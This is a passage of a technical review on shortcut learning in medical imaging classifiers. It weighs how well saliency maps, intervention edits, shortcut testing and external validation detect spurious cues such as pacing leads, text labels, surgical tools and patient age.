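The classifier gives patients with normal pumping and a lead a higher score than patients with weak pumping and no lead. It would do worst on people with untreated disease, who most need a diagnosis, but its maps would highlight the heart in every case. STEP's seed mask is too coarse to separate a thin lead from the muscle and blood around it. The scores do not prove that the lead is responsible, since patients with leads may differ in other ways. Removing the lead from the clip while leaving the heart unchanged would be a more direct test.

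Aortic stenosis can enlarge the atrium, so a classifier that uses the atrium, as Holste and colleagues' comparison model may have done, could be using a real effect of the disease. However, the effect is not specific to aortic stenosis, because other heart diseases also enlarge the atrium. The mitral leaflet in Cheng and colleagues' study might be a similar case, but nobody has confirmed what the network uses.

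A **laterality marker** is outside the body and has no connection with the lungs. Of the four cases, this is the easiest to recognise from a map.

A reviewer who accepts expected regions and rejects unexpected ones would be right about the septum and the marker but wrong about the lead and the atrium. Shortcuts without a specific location, such as brightness or frame rate, are likely to cause the same mistake as the lead, because the classifier has to detect them in some tissue and the map may well highlight the organ the doctor expected.

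### Questions about the feature

Four questions help to separate the cases. Three of them concern the feature and can be answered without running the classifier.

| Feature | Does the disease cause it? | Is it there before diagnosis? | Does it vary by site or operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened valve leaflets | Yes | Yes | Only in how they look on the screen |
| B-lines | Yes, when the lung loses air | Yes | Only in how they look on the screen |
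| Enlarged left atrium | Sometimes | Often | Little |
| Pacing lead | Indirectly, through treatment | Usually not | Yes, with treatment practice |
| Calipers and text | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Image brightness | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| The patient's age | No | Yes | The mix of patients does |

**Does the disease cause the feature?** A direct physical effect of the disease is the best candidate for a clinical sign. But a disease can also cause a pacing lead or a set of calipers to appear in the video, because a doctor suspected the disease and acted on it. A "yes" therefore supports treating the feature as a sign only if no clinician's decision was involved in producing it.

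Whether a highlighted feature would be present before diagnosis depends on when the hospital plans to use the classifier. Software that sorts an archive of finished scans can use caliper marks, but software that guides a sonographer during the examination cannot. A classifier that relies on these marks could do well on the archive and fail in live use at the same hospital, with the same machines and patients.

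A feature that varies by site or operator is suspect, but the variation alone doesn't prove that it is a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that scanner and hospital differences can accompany real differences in disease severity or visibility. A specialist hospital may have both different machines and sicker patients. Forcing a network to ignore everything that distinguishes the hospitals could remove a shortcut, suppress useful information, or do both.

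**Does the score change when someone edits the feature?** This is the only question about the classifier itself, and answering it requires an intervention test with a control edit, such as DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps. If the score changes with the feature, the classifier uses it, but the test doesn't show whether it should, because the score should depend on thickened leaflets but not on calipers.

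Whether a highlighted region is a shortcut depends on both whether the disease causes the feature there and whether the classifier's score changes with that feature. If the score changes with a feature that the disease does not cause, the classifier has a shortcut. If the score does not depend on that feature across a representative set of clips, the feature's correlation with the disease in the data does little harm in this classifier, although a retrained version might start to use it. If the score does not depend on a well-established sign, the classifier must be getting its accuracy from something else, and the analyst should find out what, even if the map highlights the right organ.

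## How reliably do saliency maps reveal shortcuts?

An intervention test can show that a classifier uses a feature, but someone must first suspect that feature. Researchers often use saliency maps to find features to test. To measure how well this works, some have planted an artefact in the training data, confirmed that the network relies on it and checked whether the maps reveal it. The planted-shortcut experiments described here used still images, mostly X-rays, and none tested an optimised mask such as STEP.

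### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" appeared only in the pre-puberty class.

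They then added the artefact to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as dependent on the artefact if more than 85 percent of these images moved to the artefact's class, and as sound if fewer than 10 percent moved, whichever artefact they added. Without this check, a map that didn't highlight the artefact might be correct, because the network might not be using it.

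The maps came from four gradient methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the artefact, using a visual similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods.

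| Images | Tag, dependent network | Tag, sound network | Blur, dependent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

When networks depended on a shortcut, their saliency maps usually marked the tag but rarely matched the blurred background. These figures are similarity scores, so they do not measure what share of shortcuts a reader would catch.

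The column for sound networks shows how closely a map resembles the tag-only map when the image contains a tag that the network ignores, so a high score is a false alarm. For the dogs, plain gradients scored 0.76 with the sound network and 0.71 with the one that relied on the tag, so a reader could easily have concluded that the wrong network relied on it. The index may exaggerate the problem, because the ideal map is blank except for the tag and any map with large blank areas will resemble it somewhat.

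Adebayo and colleagues also considered an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. They compared the maps of dependent and sound networks on such images. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation but 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. They conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, but an engineer normally has only one network and can't make this comparison. Even a visible difference would not reveal a tag that isn't in the image.

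They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning. The maps made people more cautious, but their median rating was still at the midpoint of the scale, which falls short of rejection.

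Only one group rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. Its members had received the warning and saw results from TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user supplies, so it can test for a hospital tag only if the user thinks to supply that concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's dependence on an artefact, even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. This information is frequently in a form that people cannot see, so a program that compares many maps might detect problems that a reader misses.

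### How much of the artefact does a map cover?

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested a wider range of methods on networks that detected an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added one of three artefacts to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the positive training images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The test images contained the same artefact in the same proportion, so measured accuracy rose as the shortcut became more common. With the artefact in every positive image, the AUC was almost 1.

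They measured how well a map revealed the artefact with

confounder sensitivity = artefact pixels in the top 10 percent of the map / all artefact pixels

If a tag has 600 pixels and 420 of them are among the map's top 10 percent, the sensitivity is 0.70. A random map would average 0.10.

Five of the methods explained a standard convolutional network: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates a version of the image that the network would classify differently. SHAP hides groups of pixels in many combinations and scores each group by its average effect on the output. The sixth method, Attri-Net, is a classifier that produces a map for each disease and bases its prediction on those maps.

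SHAP performed extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the small tag is more likely to fit inside one of SHAP's pixel groups. Attri-Net gave the most balanced results and was the only method that marked the lines in a way people could interpret. The gradient methods performed poorly. Guided backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the shortcut, so its maps provided little evidence of whether the network had learned it.

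The test favours artefacts with strong effects, because Sun and colleagues included only images where adding or removing the artefact reversed the prediction. A tag that raised a score from 0.60 to 0.90 would not qualify, although it could matter a great deal. The selection also complicates the false-alarm measure. If adding a tag reverses the prediction of a network trained on images without tags, the tag clearly affects that network, and a faithful map should mark it. Sun and colleagues would count this as a false alarm, because they say that an ideal map should give the artefact no weight when the training data did not contain it.

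The MICCAI Educational Challenge tutorial includes a small experiment of the same kind, with a saved run from 2026. The X-rays measure 64 by 64 pixels, and a bright square of 8 by 8 pixels appears in the upper left corner for pneumonia and the lower right for normal lungs. The network classified every marked test image correctly but only 67.1 percent of the unmarked ones. Always answering "pneumonia" would have scored roughly 62 percent. On one marked pneumonia image, replacing the marker with grey lowered the probability of pneumonia from almost 1 to 0.40. The maps of that image differed widely:

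| Method | Share of the map inside the marker | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 57% | 0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | 27% | 0.89 |
| Plain gradients | 26% | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | 0.78 |

The marker covers 1.6 percent of the image, so a uniform map would give it 1.6 percent of the total weight. The Grad-CAM map gave it only slightly more. Grad-CAM still had the second-best deletion score, so a good faithfulness score does not guarantee that a map reveals a known shortcut.

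Occlusion is the closest of these methods to a deletion mask, and its result is encouraging for perturbation methods. However, the occluding patch was exactly the size of the marker, and an analyst who doesn't know what the shortcut is could not choose a patch size to match it.

An optimised mask that replaces hidden regions with blur could miss the blurred background used by Adebayo and colleagues, because blurring the background again would hardly change it.

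### Maps that look right and models that fail

Other researchers leave the images unaltered and compare maps with radiologists' annotations. In the CheXlocalize benchmark (2022), described in The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and others tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions visible in chest X-rays. All the methods were worse than radiologists at locating the disease. The researchers suspect that the maps' low resolution is partly responsible. Software enlarges maps of 14 by 14 values to fit images that are typically 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each value covers about 143 by 143 pixels.

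A 2021 study by Arun and others also examined how well saliency maps locate abnormalities in medical images. According to Sun and colleagues, the study extended earlier randomisation checks to this task but, like those checks, considered only gradient-based methods.

Like the pointing game, comparisons with radiologists' annotations measure plausibility and do not directly show how well maps reveal shortcuts.

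In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption that networks with better-looking maps also do better on new data. They built two chest X-ray data sets with known shortcuts. In one, 90 percent of the training images with an enlarged heart came from one source. In the other, most of the training images with pneumonia were taken with the X-ray beam passing in one direction. They reversed both patterns in the test images, so a network that relied on either shortcut would do badly on them.

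They trained some networks normally and others with several methods meant to direct them towards the relevant region. One method scrambled everything outside the region during training. ActDiff penalised differences between the network's internal responses to the full and scrambled images. GradMask penalised large gradients outside the region. The table shows the AUC on the reversed test images and the overlap (intersection over union) between occlusion maps and the relevant region, averaged over ten training runs.

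| Training | Source shortcut: AUC | Source shortcut: overlap | Beam shortcut: AUC | Beam shortcut: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

With the beam shortcut, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap fell from 0.08 to 0.04. A reviewer choosing between these two networks by their maps would have picked the one with an AUC of 0.20, which usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones. The maps were also little help in telling that network from one trained without the shortcut, which had an AUC of 0.76 and an overlap of 0.11.

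In artificial images where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, better maps were indeed associated with better performance. The difference fits the idea that maps work best for local artefacts. The direction of the beam changes the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can use that shortcut while its map highlights the anatomy.

Viviano and colleagues warn that they used small samples and large differences between training and test data. Their relevant region for an enlarged heart was a large circle that excluded the edges of the image, so overlap with it is a crude measure of whether the map marked the heart.

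### What the impossibility theorem says

These experiments tested particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what maps can guarantee about any network, with a theorem that covers methods that are both complete and linear.

A method is **complete** if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, which may be a black image or a set of training images:

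sum of all attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A **linear** method gives each feature the value it would get from its own function alone when the model is a sum of functions of individual features. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether small changes to a feature, such as the pixels of a watermark, affect the output. The user sees only the attribution and decides between "no effect" and "some effect". Specificity is the worst-case probability of a correct answer for models where the feature has no effect, and sensitivity is the same for models where it has one. The theorem states that

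specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each and so reaches the same limit. The theorem holds for any two local behaviours the user might want to tell apart.

The proof uses Bilodeau and colleagues' result that, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. Two models can therefore give a feature the same attribution even though the feature has an effect in only one of them. The user cannot distinguish these models by the attribution, so must answer "some effect" with the same probability q for both. That answer is wrong for the model where the feature has no effect and right for the other, so specificity is at most 1 − q and sensitivity at most q.

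The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about, and that the possible models include piecewise linear functions. Both assumptions generally hold for neural networks in ordinary use.

The simplified stenosis classifier shows a similar ambiguity. It is classifier A in this table, and classifier B needs both regions for a high score:

| Visible in the clip | Classifier A | Classifier B |
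|---|---|---|
| Valve and text label | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Valve only | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Text label only | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

SHAP averages a region's effect over the possible orders of revealing the regions. In classifier A, the label adds 0.90 if it is revealed before the valve and nothing if it is revealed after, so its average effect is 0.45. In classifier B, the label adds 0.45 in either order. The valve also gets 0.45 in both classifiers, so their maps are identical. Yet removing the label has no effect on A's score and lowers B's from 0.95 to 0.50.

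Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images all five were comparable to guessing. In the image test, the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature and changed it by up to 10 percent of its range. A hospital tag covers many pixels, so this experiment is weak evidence about whether maps can reveal one.

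The theorem also allows methods to succeed in particular cases. SHAP, one of the methods it covers, did very well at finding the tags in Sun and colleagues' networks. The theorem describes the worst case over all possible models, whereas those networks had learned a conspicuous artefact that could reverse their predictions.

Related results concern correlated features, which are common in medical data. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a more positive result for attributions to groups of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders all the features, not that attributions sum to the model's output. The proof assumes only the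 Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. For example, if two training runs produce equally accurate stenosis classifiers, one using the valve and the other the label, a ranking that stays the same across runs must be wrong about one of them.

### Why extremal perturbations fall outside the theorem

An extremal perturbation is not complete, because its mask values add up to the chosen area whatever the classifier's output. It is also not linear, because including one region in that fixed area leaves less room for others. Even if a classifier adds the effects of the valve and the label, a stronger label effect can remove the valve from the mask when the valve's effect has not changed.

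A mask also comes with a measured class score. If the mask keeps only the text label, classifier A gives 0.95 and classifier B gives 0.50, so the score distinguishes two classifiers that SHAP cannot. A reader who sees only the coloured region cannot make this distinction.

The theorem therefore doesn't directly settle how reliable extremal perturbations are, but that isn't evidence that they work. Plain gradients are not complete either, and they did badly in the image experiments. A mask for classifier A may also show only one of its two sufficient regions. A planted-shortcut experiment with optimised masks would be more informative than the theorem, especially if it used echocardiograms and included artefacts without a clear location.

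### The case for looking at maps

The negative results are mainly a reason not to use saliency maps to certify that a model is sound. Maps still have advantages for finding possible shortcuts to test. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a team can look at thousands of clips. Unlike TCAV, it also doesn't require a list of suspected shortcuts in advance.

Maps have revealed real faults as well as planted ones. Bransby and colleagues' maps showed a network responding to text around echocardiogram images, and maps helped expose the laterality markers in the covid-19 X-rays. In Viviano and colleagues' experiment with two image sources, the average of 500 maps put more weight on the shoulders when the network had trained with the shortcut. Averaging worked there because the shoulders are in roughly the same place in every X-ray. It would be less useful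 for calipers, whose position varies from clip to clip.

These successes involved cues with a visible location. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone checking for a visible artefact to compute the map on inputs that contain it, for the class that the artefact predicts. For the invented hospital, this means mapping the stenosis score on clips that carry the text label.

Reliability also depends on the method, as the gap between Grad-CAM and occlusion in the tutorial shows. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, which covers about 409 brain imaging studies, found that researchers often choose a method without considering its known weaknesses.

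*ExSum* (2022) points out that people who say a model relies on a watermark usually mean that it would do so in any image with that watermark. A single map is an easy way to form this hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

### How much should a map change a reviewer's mind?

A saliency map's value as evidence depends on how often readers flag models that use a shortcut and how often they flag models that don't. None of the experiments above measured these rates for medical video. The invented example below shows how they would affect the map's value.

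Suppose that 20 percent of models use a shortcut. After looking at the maps, readers flag 60 percent of these models and 20 percent of the sound ones. For 1,000 models, this gives:

| | Readers flag the map | Readers find the map clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses a shortcut | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Model is sound | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Of the 720 models with clean maps, 80 use a shortcut, so a clean map lowers the probability of a shortcut from 20 percent to about 11 percent. Of the 280 flagged models, 120 use one, so a flagged map raises the probability to about 43 percent. That is high enough to justify an intervention test, even though more than half of the flagged models don't use a shortcut.

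The rates will differ between kinds of shortcut. The next table keeps the starting probability at 20 percent and uses hypothetical rates for two shortcuts, a bright text label and a difference in image brightness.

| Shortcut | Flagged if the model uses it | Flagged if the model is sound | Probability after a clean map | Probability after a flagged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright text label | 90% | 10% | 3% | 69% |
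| Mixture of shortcuts | 60% | 20% | 11% | 43% |
| Image brightness | 25% | 20% | 19% | 24% |

A saliency map that highlights nothing suspicious would be fairly good evidence that the model doesn't rely on a bright text label, but almost no evidence that it doesn't rely on a brightness shortcut. A reviewer who reports "no sign of shortcuts" in the maps should therefore say which shortcuts the maps could have revealed.

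If a second clean map were independent of the first, it would lower the probability in the mixed case from 11 to about 6 percent. But maps of the same model made with the same method tend to fail in the same way, so a second map usually lowers it less. If Grad-CAM is too coarse to show a small label in one clip, it will probably miss the label in the next clip too.

The starting probability matters just as much. A reviewer who knows about the "VALVE LAB" label in the invented hospital might put the probability of a shortcut at 70 percent before seeing any maps. With the rates from the mixed case, a clean map would lower it only to about 54 percent, so a shortcut would still be more likely than not.

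## What tests are needed besides a map to validate a diagnostic model?

The team needs intervention tests whether a map looks suspicious or clean. They can change a suspected feature in the clips or training data, or look for patients who have the feature or the disease but not both.

### Removing, inserting and moving a feature

A control edit helps to separate the effect of losing a text label from the effect of the editing itself. The analyst makes a similar change to something that should not matter, such as another piece of text of the same size, and subtracts its effect:

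net effect = change in score after the label edit − change in score after the control edit

Removing a feature and inserting it can give different results. The table compares two hypothetical stenosis classifiers. One gives a high score whenever the video shows either a diseased valve or the label "VALVE LAB". The label affects the other's score only when the valve also looks diseased.

| Edit | Either is enough | Label counts only with a diseased valve |
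|---|---|---|
| Remove the label from a stenosis clip | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.50 |
| Insert the label into a healthy clip | 0.05 → 0.95 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

An analyst needs to test both removing and inserting labels, because removal alone would clear the classifier in the middle column and insertion alone would clear the other. Protserov and colleagues describe a study of skin cancer classifiers that used both kinds of test. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, colour charts appear beside benign growths and never beside malignant ones. The researchers pasted charts into the malignant photographs and erased them from the benign ones, which showed that trained classifiers had learned the connection.

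Moving a feature helps show whether the classifier responds to the feature itself or to its position. If the words raise the score when placed in the lower left corner but not in the upper right, the classifier probably responds to bright pixels in a familiar place rather than to the shapes of the letters.

Contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, so the analyst has to change the whole clip, for example by giving ward clips the contrast typical of the specialist room. The control is a change of similar size that does not make the ward clips look more like those from the specialist room.

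To find more features to test in covid-19 X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also frequently added or removed laterality markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the transformed X-rays the opposite diagnosis. Because the networks changed several features at once, the result doesn't show how much each one contributed, but it provides a list of features to edit one at a time.

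### The region alone and the background alone

If the diagnosis is supposed to come from the valve, a classifier should do well on the valve region alone and poorly on the rest of the clip. Running the existing classifier on partial clips amounts to applying a large preservation or deletion mask, so it raises the same doubts about what replaces the removed pixels. Training a new classifier on each part avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the result shows how much diagnostic information each part contains, not which part the original classifier uses.

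Suppose the invented hospital has a test set of 600 clips, one per patient. The label appears in 100 of the 150 stenosis clips and in 50 of the 450 others. A program that used nothing except the label would have

AUC = 0.5 + (share of stenosis clips with the label − share of other clips with the label) / 2

which is 0.5 + (0.667 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.78. If a classifier trained only on the corner of the screen reaches about this value, the team knows that a strong shortcut is available. It doesn't yet know whether the original classifier uses it.

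If a model performs well on video with the valve cut out, the result is harder to interpret. The model may be using the label, the zoom setting or heart muscle thickened by the disease, and only the last of these is a medical effect. It may also be using the hole itself, since a hole that follows the valve's outline still shows the valve's size and shape.

Training on the right region doesn't remove shortcuts within it. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes earlier work by Bassi and Attux, who isolated the lungs in chest X-rays before classifying them. Their heat maps agreed with the areas radiologists considered important, but the researchers still found evidence of bias from the databases.

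### Moving tools and changing light in gallbladder surgery

Researchers can also break the correlation between a feature and the label during training, as Bransby and colleagues did by swapping the surroundings of echocardiograms. In October 2026, Protserov and colleagues published a study of this approach in surgical video, testing part of it with real changes in the scene instead of software edits.

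The model assists with laparoscopic cholecystectomy, which is gallbladder removal through small cuts using a camera. It divides each frame into a safe zone for cutting, a dangerous zone and background. Because it segments single frames and does not diagnose clips, the results apply to diagnostic video classifiers only by analogy.

The data were 2,627 annotated images from 289 videos, recorded at 136 institutions in 37 countries. Tool position and lighting both predict the safe zone, because surgeons mostly work and point the camera's light there. Tools appear in 2,473 of the images, so the model had few examples of tissue without them.

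To test whether the model's predictions depended on the tools, Protserov and colleagues selected 23 short segments of test video in which the tools moved and the background stayed almost still. They outlined the tools in every frame, then chose 50 pairs of frames per video between which the tools had moved far and the remaining pixels had hardly changed. They compared the model's two predictions for each pair using the Dice coefficient, averaged over the three zones. A score of 1 means the predictions were identical.

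The ordinary model averaged 0.87, with individual videos ranging from 0.67 to 0.97. In the printed examples, the predicted safe zone grew where an instrument was present. Even a sound model might not reach 1, because a tool hides different tissue in each frame.

The researchers then cut 215 tool images out of the training videos and pasted them into training images at random positions and angles. They compared this with pasting tool-shaped black patches and with two existing methods for reducing shortcuts: DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on unbiased data, and MARG-CTRL, which changes the loss function.

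| Training | Mean consistency | Lowest video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.873 | 0.668 |
| One tool pasted | 0.893 | 0.698 |
| Two tools pasted | 0.908 | 0.765 |
| Three tools pasted | 0.897 | 0.780 |
| One black patch | 0.876 | 0.674 |
| Two black patches | 0.879 | 0.652 |
| DFR | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| MARG-CTRL | 0.897 | 0.714 |

With two pasted tools, Protserov and colleagues report a gain of 4 percentage points on average and 9 in the most inconsistent cases (3.5 and 9.7 from the unrounded scores). The larger figure compares each model's lowest video score, and the two scores may come from different videos. The black patches are a valuable control because pasting anything into an image hides tissue, which can make a network more robust in general. The patches also hid tissue but brought almost no benefit, so the improvement seems to depend on the appearance of real tools.

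Either four or six of the 23 videos did not improve (the article gives both counts), and the researchers found no clear cause. In a further test on two videos from another collection, in which software outlined the tools, the gain was always positive and grew with the distance between tool positions.

For the lighting test, the researchers simulated light by brightening a round area of each test image, 50 times with different settings, and compared the new predictions with the original one. Predictions changed most when the light fell inside the predicted safe zone. In those cases, an average of 5 percent of the pixels that the model had classified as dangerous became safe, and another 5 percent became background. After training with random bright spots, these figures fell to 1.5 and 3.3 percent.

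The light test is weaker evidence than the tool test because the researchers trained and tested the model with the same kind of artificial bright spot. A surgeon's lamp also creates shadows and reflections that the bright spot doesn't reproduce. The tool test used real movement, so the model couldn't pass just by being robust to pasted images.

Neither test measures whether predictions are correct, since a model that labeled every pixel as background would be perfectly consistent. Protserov and colleagues therefore checked accuracy on the annotated images. The model trained with pasted tools and bright spots was about as accurate as the ordinary one, or slightly better. They expected no large gain, because the test images contain the same correlations as the training images. A larger gain should appear with less experienced surgeons, who may hold the tools or the light in the wrong place,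 but the researchers have not yet tested this.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes age

Researchers cannot remove a patient's age from an echocardiogram or transfer it to another one. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) intervened on the network instead, using still images, mostly chest X-rays.

Brown and colleagues' test, ShorT, starts with a network that detects a disease and adds an output that predicts age. During training, corrections from the age output also adjust the layers that both outputs share. Strengthening these corrections increases the information about age in the shared layers, and reversing them reduces it. Brown and colleagues trained the classifier from five random starts at each of 25 correction strengths, producing 125 versions.

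For every version they measured two things. They froze the shared layers and trained a simple predictor on them, and its average error in years showed how much information about age the layers contained. They also measured how much the classifier's error rates changed with the patient's age. They call this quantity separation, s, and over d years performance changes by a factor of about

e^(s·d)

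If versions with less age information consistently have more equal error rates, the classifier was using age as a shortcut. The test shows this as a negative correlation between age error and separation.

Brown and colleagues checked the method on effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, by dropping selected patients to strengthen or weaken the link with age.

| Data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUC | Correlation |
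|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Link removed | About zero | 0.883 | 0.12, not significant |

The AUC was highest where the shortcut was strongest, so a team that looked only at AUC would have preferred the worst data set. The experiment also shows that finding age information in a network isn't enough, because networks that encode age about equally well can depend on it very differently. Among versions with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by about 1.6 percent per decade of life when the link had been removed and by 47 percent when it had been strengthened.

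In a separate test on an enlarged heart, unfairness between Black and white patients rose with the amount of information about race. Some versions of the model were fairer than the original and no less accurate. The result for a skin classifier was less clear. Its error rates for acne varied greatly with age, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, but the correlation was only −0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is probably not the main cause. However, the correlation is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the acne result is better read as a lack of clear evidence than as proof that the classifier ignores age.

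ShorT also defines a shortcut more narrowly than most other work. Brown and colleagues accept that age can be useful medical evidence, and they count its use as a shortcut only when it makes the model less fair without considerably improving performance. A team with a different idea of fairness could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same networks.

The method needs a record of the attribute for every patient and enough patients in each group. It detects whether a training procedure produces a shortcut, but not how much the shortcut matters in one finished model. It also requires training a family of networks, so a hospital cannot apply it to a closed program it has bought.

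### Patients from other rooms and other hospitals

The hospital with the closed program can still compare groups of patients using only the scores and patient records. In the invented test set, a program that used only the label had an AUC of 0.78. Every clip from the specialist room has the label and no clip from the ward does, so that program's AUC would be 0.50 within each location. A classifier that keeps an AUC of 0.90 within each location must be using something besides the label.

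This comparison can miss a cue that varies within each room, such as a second machine that staff reserve for the sickest patients. It can also raise a false alarm if the ward's stenosis patients have milder disease, because the AUC will then be lower there even for a classifier that uses only the valve.

Data from new hospitals provide a harder test. Ishikawa (2026), in *External benchmarking of lung ultrasound models for pneumothorax-related signs*, tested a published lung ultrasound video classifier on 280 clips from 190 publicly accessible videos. The classifier detects whether the lung slides against the chest wall during breathing. Absent sliding can be a sign of pneumothorax, which is air in the space between the lung and chest wall. The classifier's AUC was 0.96 on data similar to its development data and 0.71 on the new clips.

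A drop this large shows that the model does not transfer, but it does not explain why. The type of ultrasound probe was one possible explanation, but the AUC was still just 0.72 when Ishikawa kept only clips from linear probes, so probe shape explains little of the drop.

Dividing the clips by clinical sign was more informative. The average score for absent sliding was 0.50 in clips without sliding and 0.19 in normal clips. Clips with lung pulse, in which the lung twitches with the heartbeat but does not slide, should also have scored high, but they scored 0.14, which was not significantly different from normal. A single AUC would not have revealed this error, and neither would a saliency map that highlighted the moving edge of the lung.

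DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for their covid-19 classifiers' drop in performance at new hospitals. Simpler networks lost as much performance, so network size was not the cause. Some patients with a positive laboratory test may have had no visible disease, so the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19. The drop remained, which left reliance on shortcuts as the best remaining explanation.

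They also trained classifiers on positive and negative X-rays from a single region of Spain, which seemed safer than combining sources from different countries. These classifiers did well on held-out X-rays from the same collections but poorly on the other data set.

A good result at a new hospital can also mislead, because the shortcut may exist there too. The surgical videos came from 136 institutions, yet Protserov and colleagues expect the same correlation wherever experienced surgeons operate. Before choosing an external site, a team should therefore ask which suspected cues will differ there.

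### Can validation replace explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations cannot replace validation. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they accept that explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour, but not that they can support a single prediction. Their objection is that a doctor looking at the explanation for one patient usually cannot tell whether it is sensible and falls back on intuition. A heat map over the valve then makes the doctor more confident without providing evidence about whether the diagnosis is right. The model's error rate in similar patients would be more useful.

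Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises an article in which Babic and colleagues use "ersatz understanding" to mean the false impression that an after-the-fact rationalisation has made a model clearer. The review *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work.

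Cinà and colleagues reply that validation and explanation are a false choice. They argue that every medical model needs thorough evaluation, and that whether it also needs an explanation is a separate question. They think explanations have uses that trials do not cover, such as letting developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial and helping doctors notice faults that no one anticipated. They also reject the comparison with drugs and think a diagnostic model is more like an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because the operator has to understand how it can fail.

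They add that trial participants often do not represent ordinary patients, and that trial results can be out of date by the time they appear. These criticisms are fair, but they don't make a saliency map more accurate.

Their argument is least convincing for images, as they partly concede. A doctor knows what blood glucose means when an explanation of a health record singles it out, but when a map highlights a kidney, nobody can tell from the map whether the model responds to the kidney or to something else in the same pixels.

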